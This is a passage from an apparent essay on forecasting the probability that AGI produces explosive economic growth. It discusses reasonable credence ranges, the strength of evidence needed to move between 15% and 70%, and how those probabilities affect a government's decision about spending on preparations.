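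The lower limit is less firm than the upper one. Most respondents to the 2026 survey put the chance of 30% growth at 10% or less, even if AI progressed rapidly. They were judging a narrower event, but their answers make it hard to call a credence of 8% unreasonable. The argument for intermediate credences counts strongly against a credence of 1%, less against 5% and hardly at all against 10%.

The argument for intermediate credences also leaves a wide range open, because 15% and 70% are both intermediate. At 15%, the odds are more than five to one against explosive growth, while at 70% they are more than two to one in favour. To move from 15% to 70%, a forecaster would need evidence that is about 13 times as likely in a world where AGI leads to explosive growth as in one where it doesn't.

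The difference can change what people should do. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save it $4 billion if growth exploded. The spending is worthwhile only if the probability of explosive growth is above 25%, so an official who puts it at 15% should refuse and one who puts it at 70% should agree. If the preparations would save $20 billion, the threshold falls to 5%, so both officials should agree, but one who puts the probability at 1% should still refuse.
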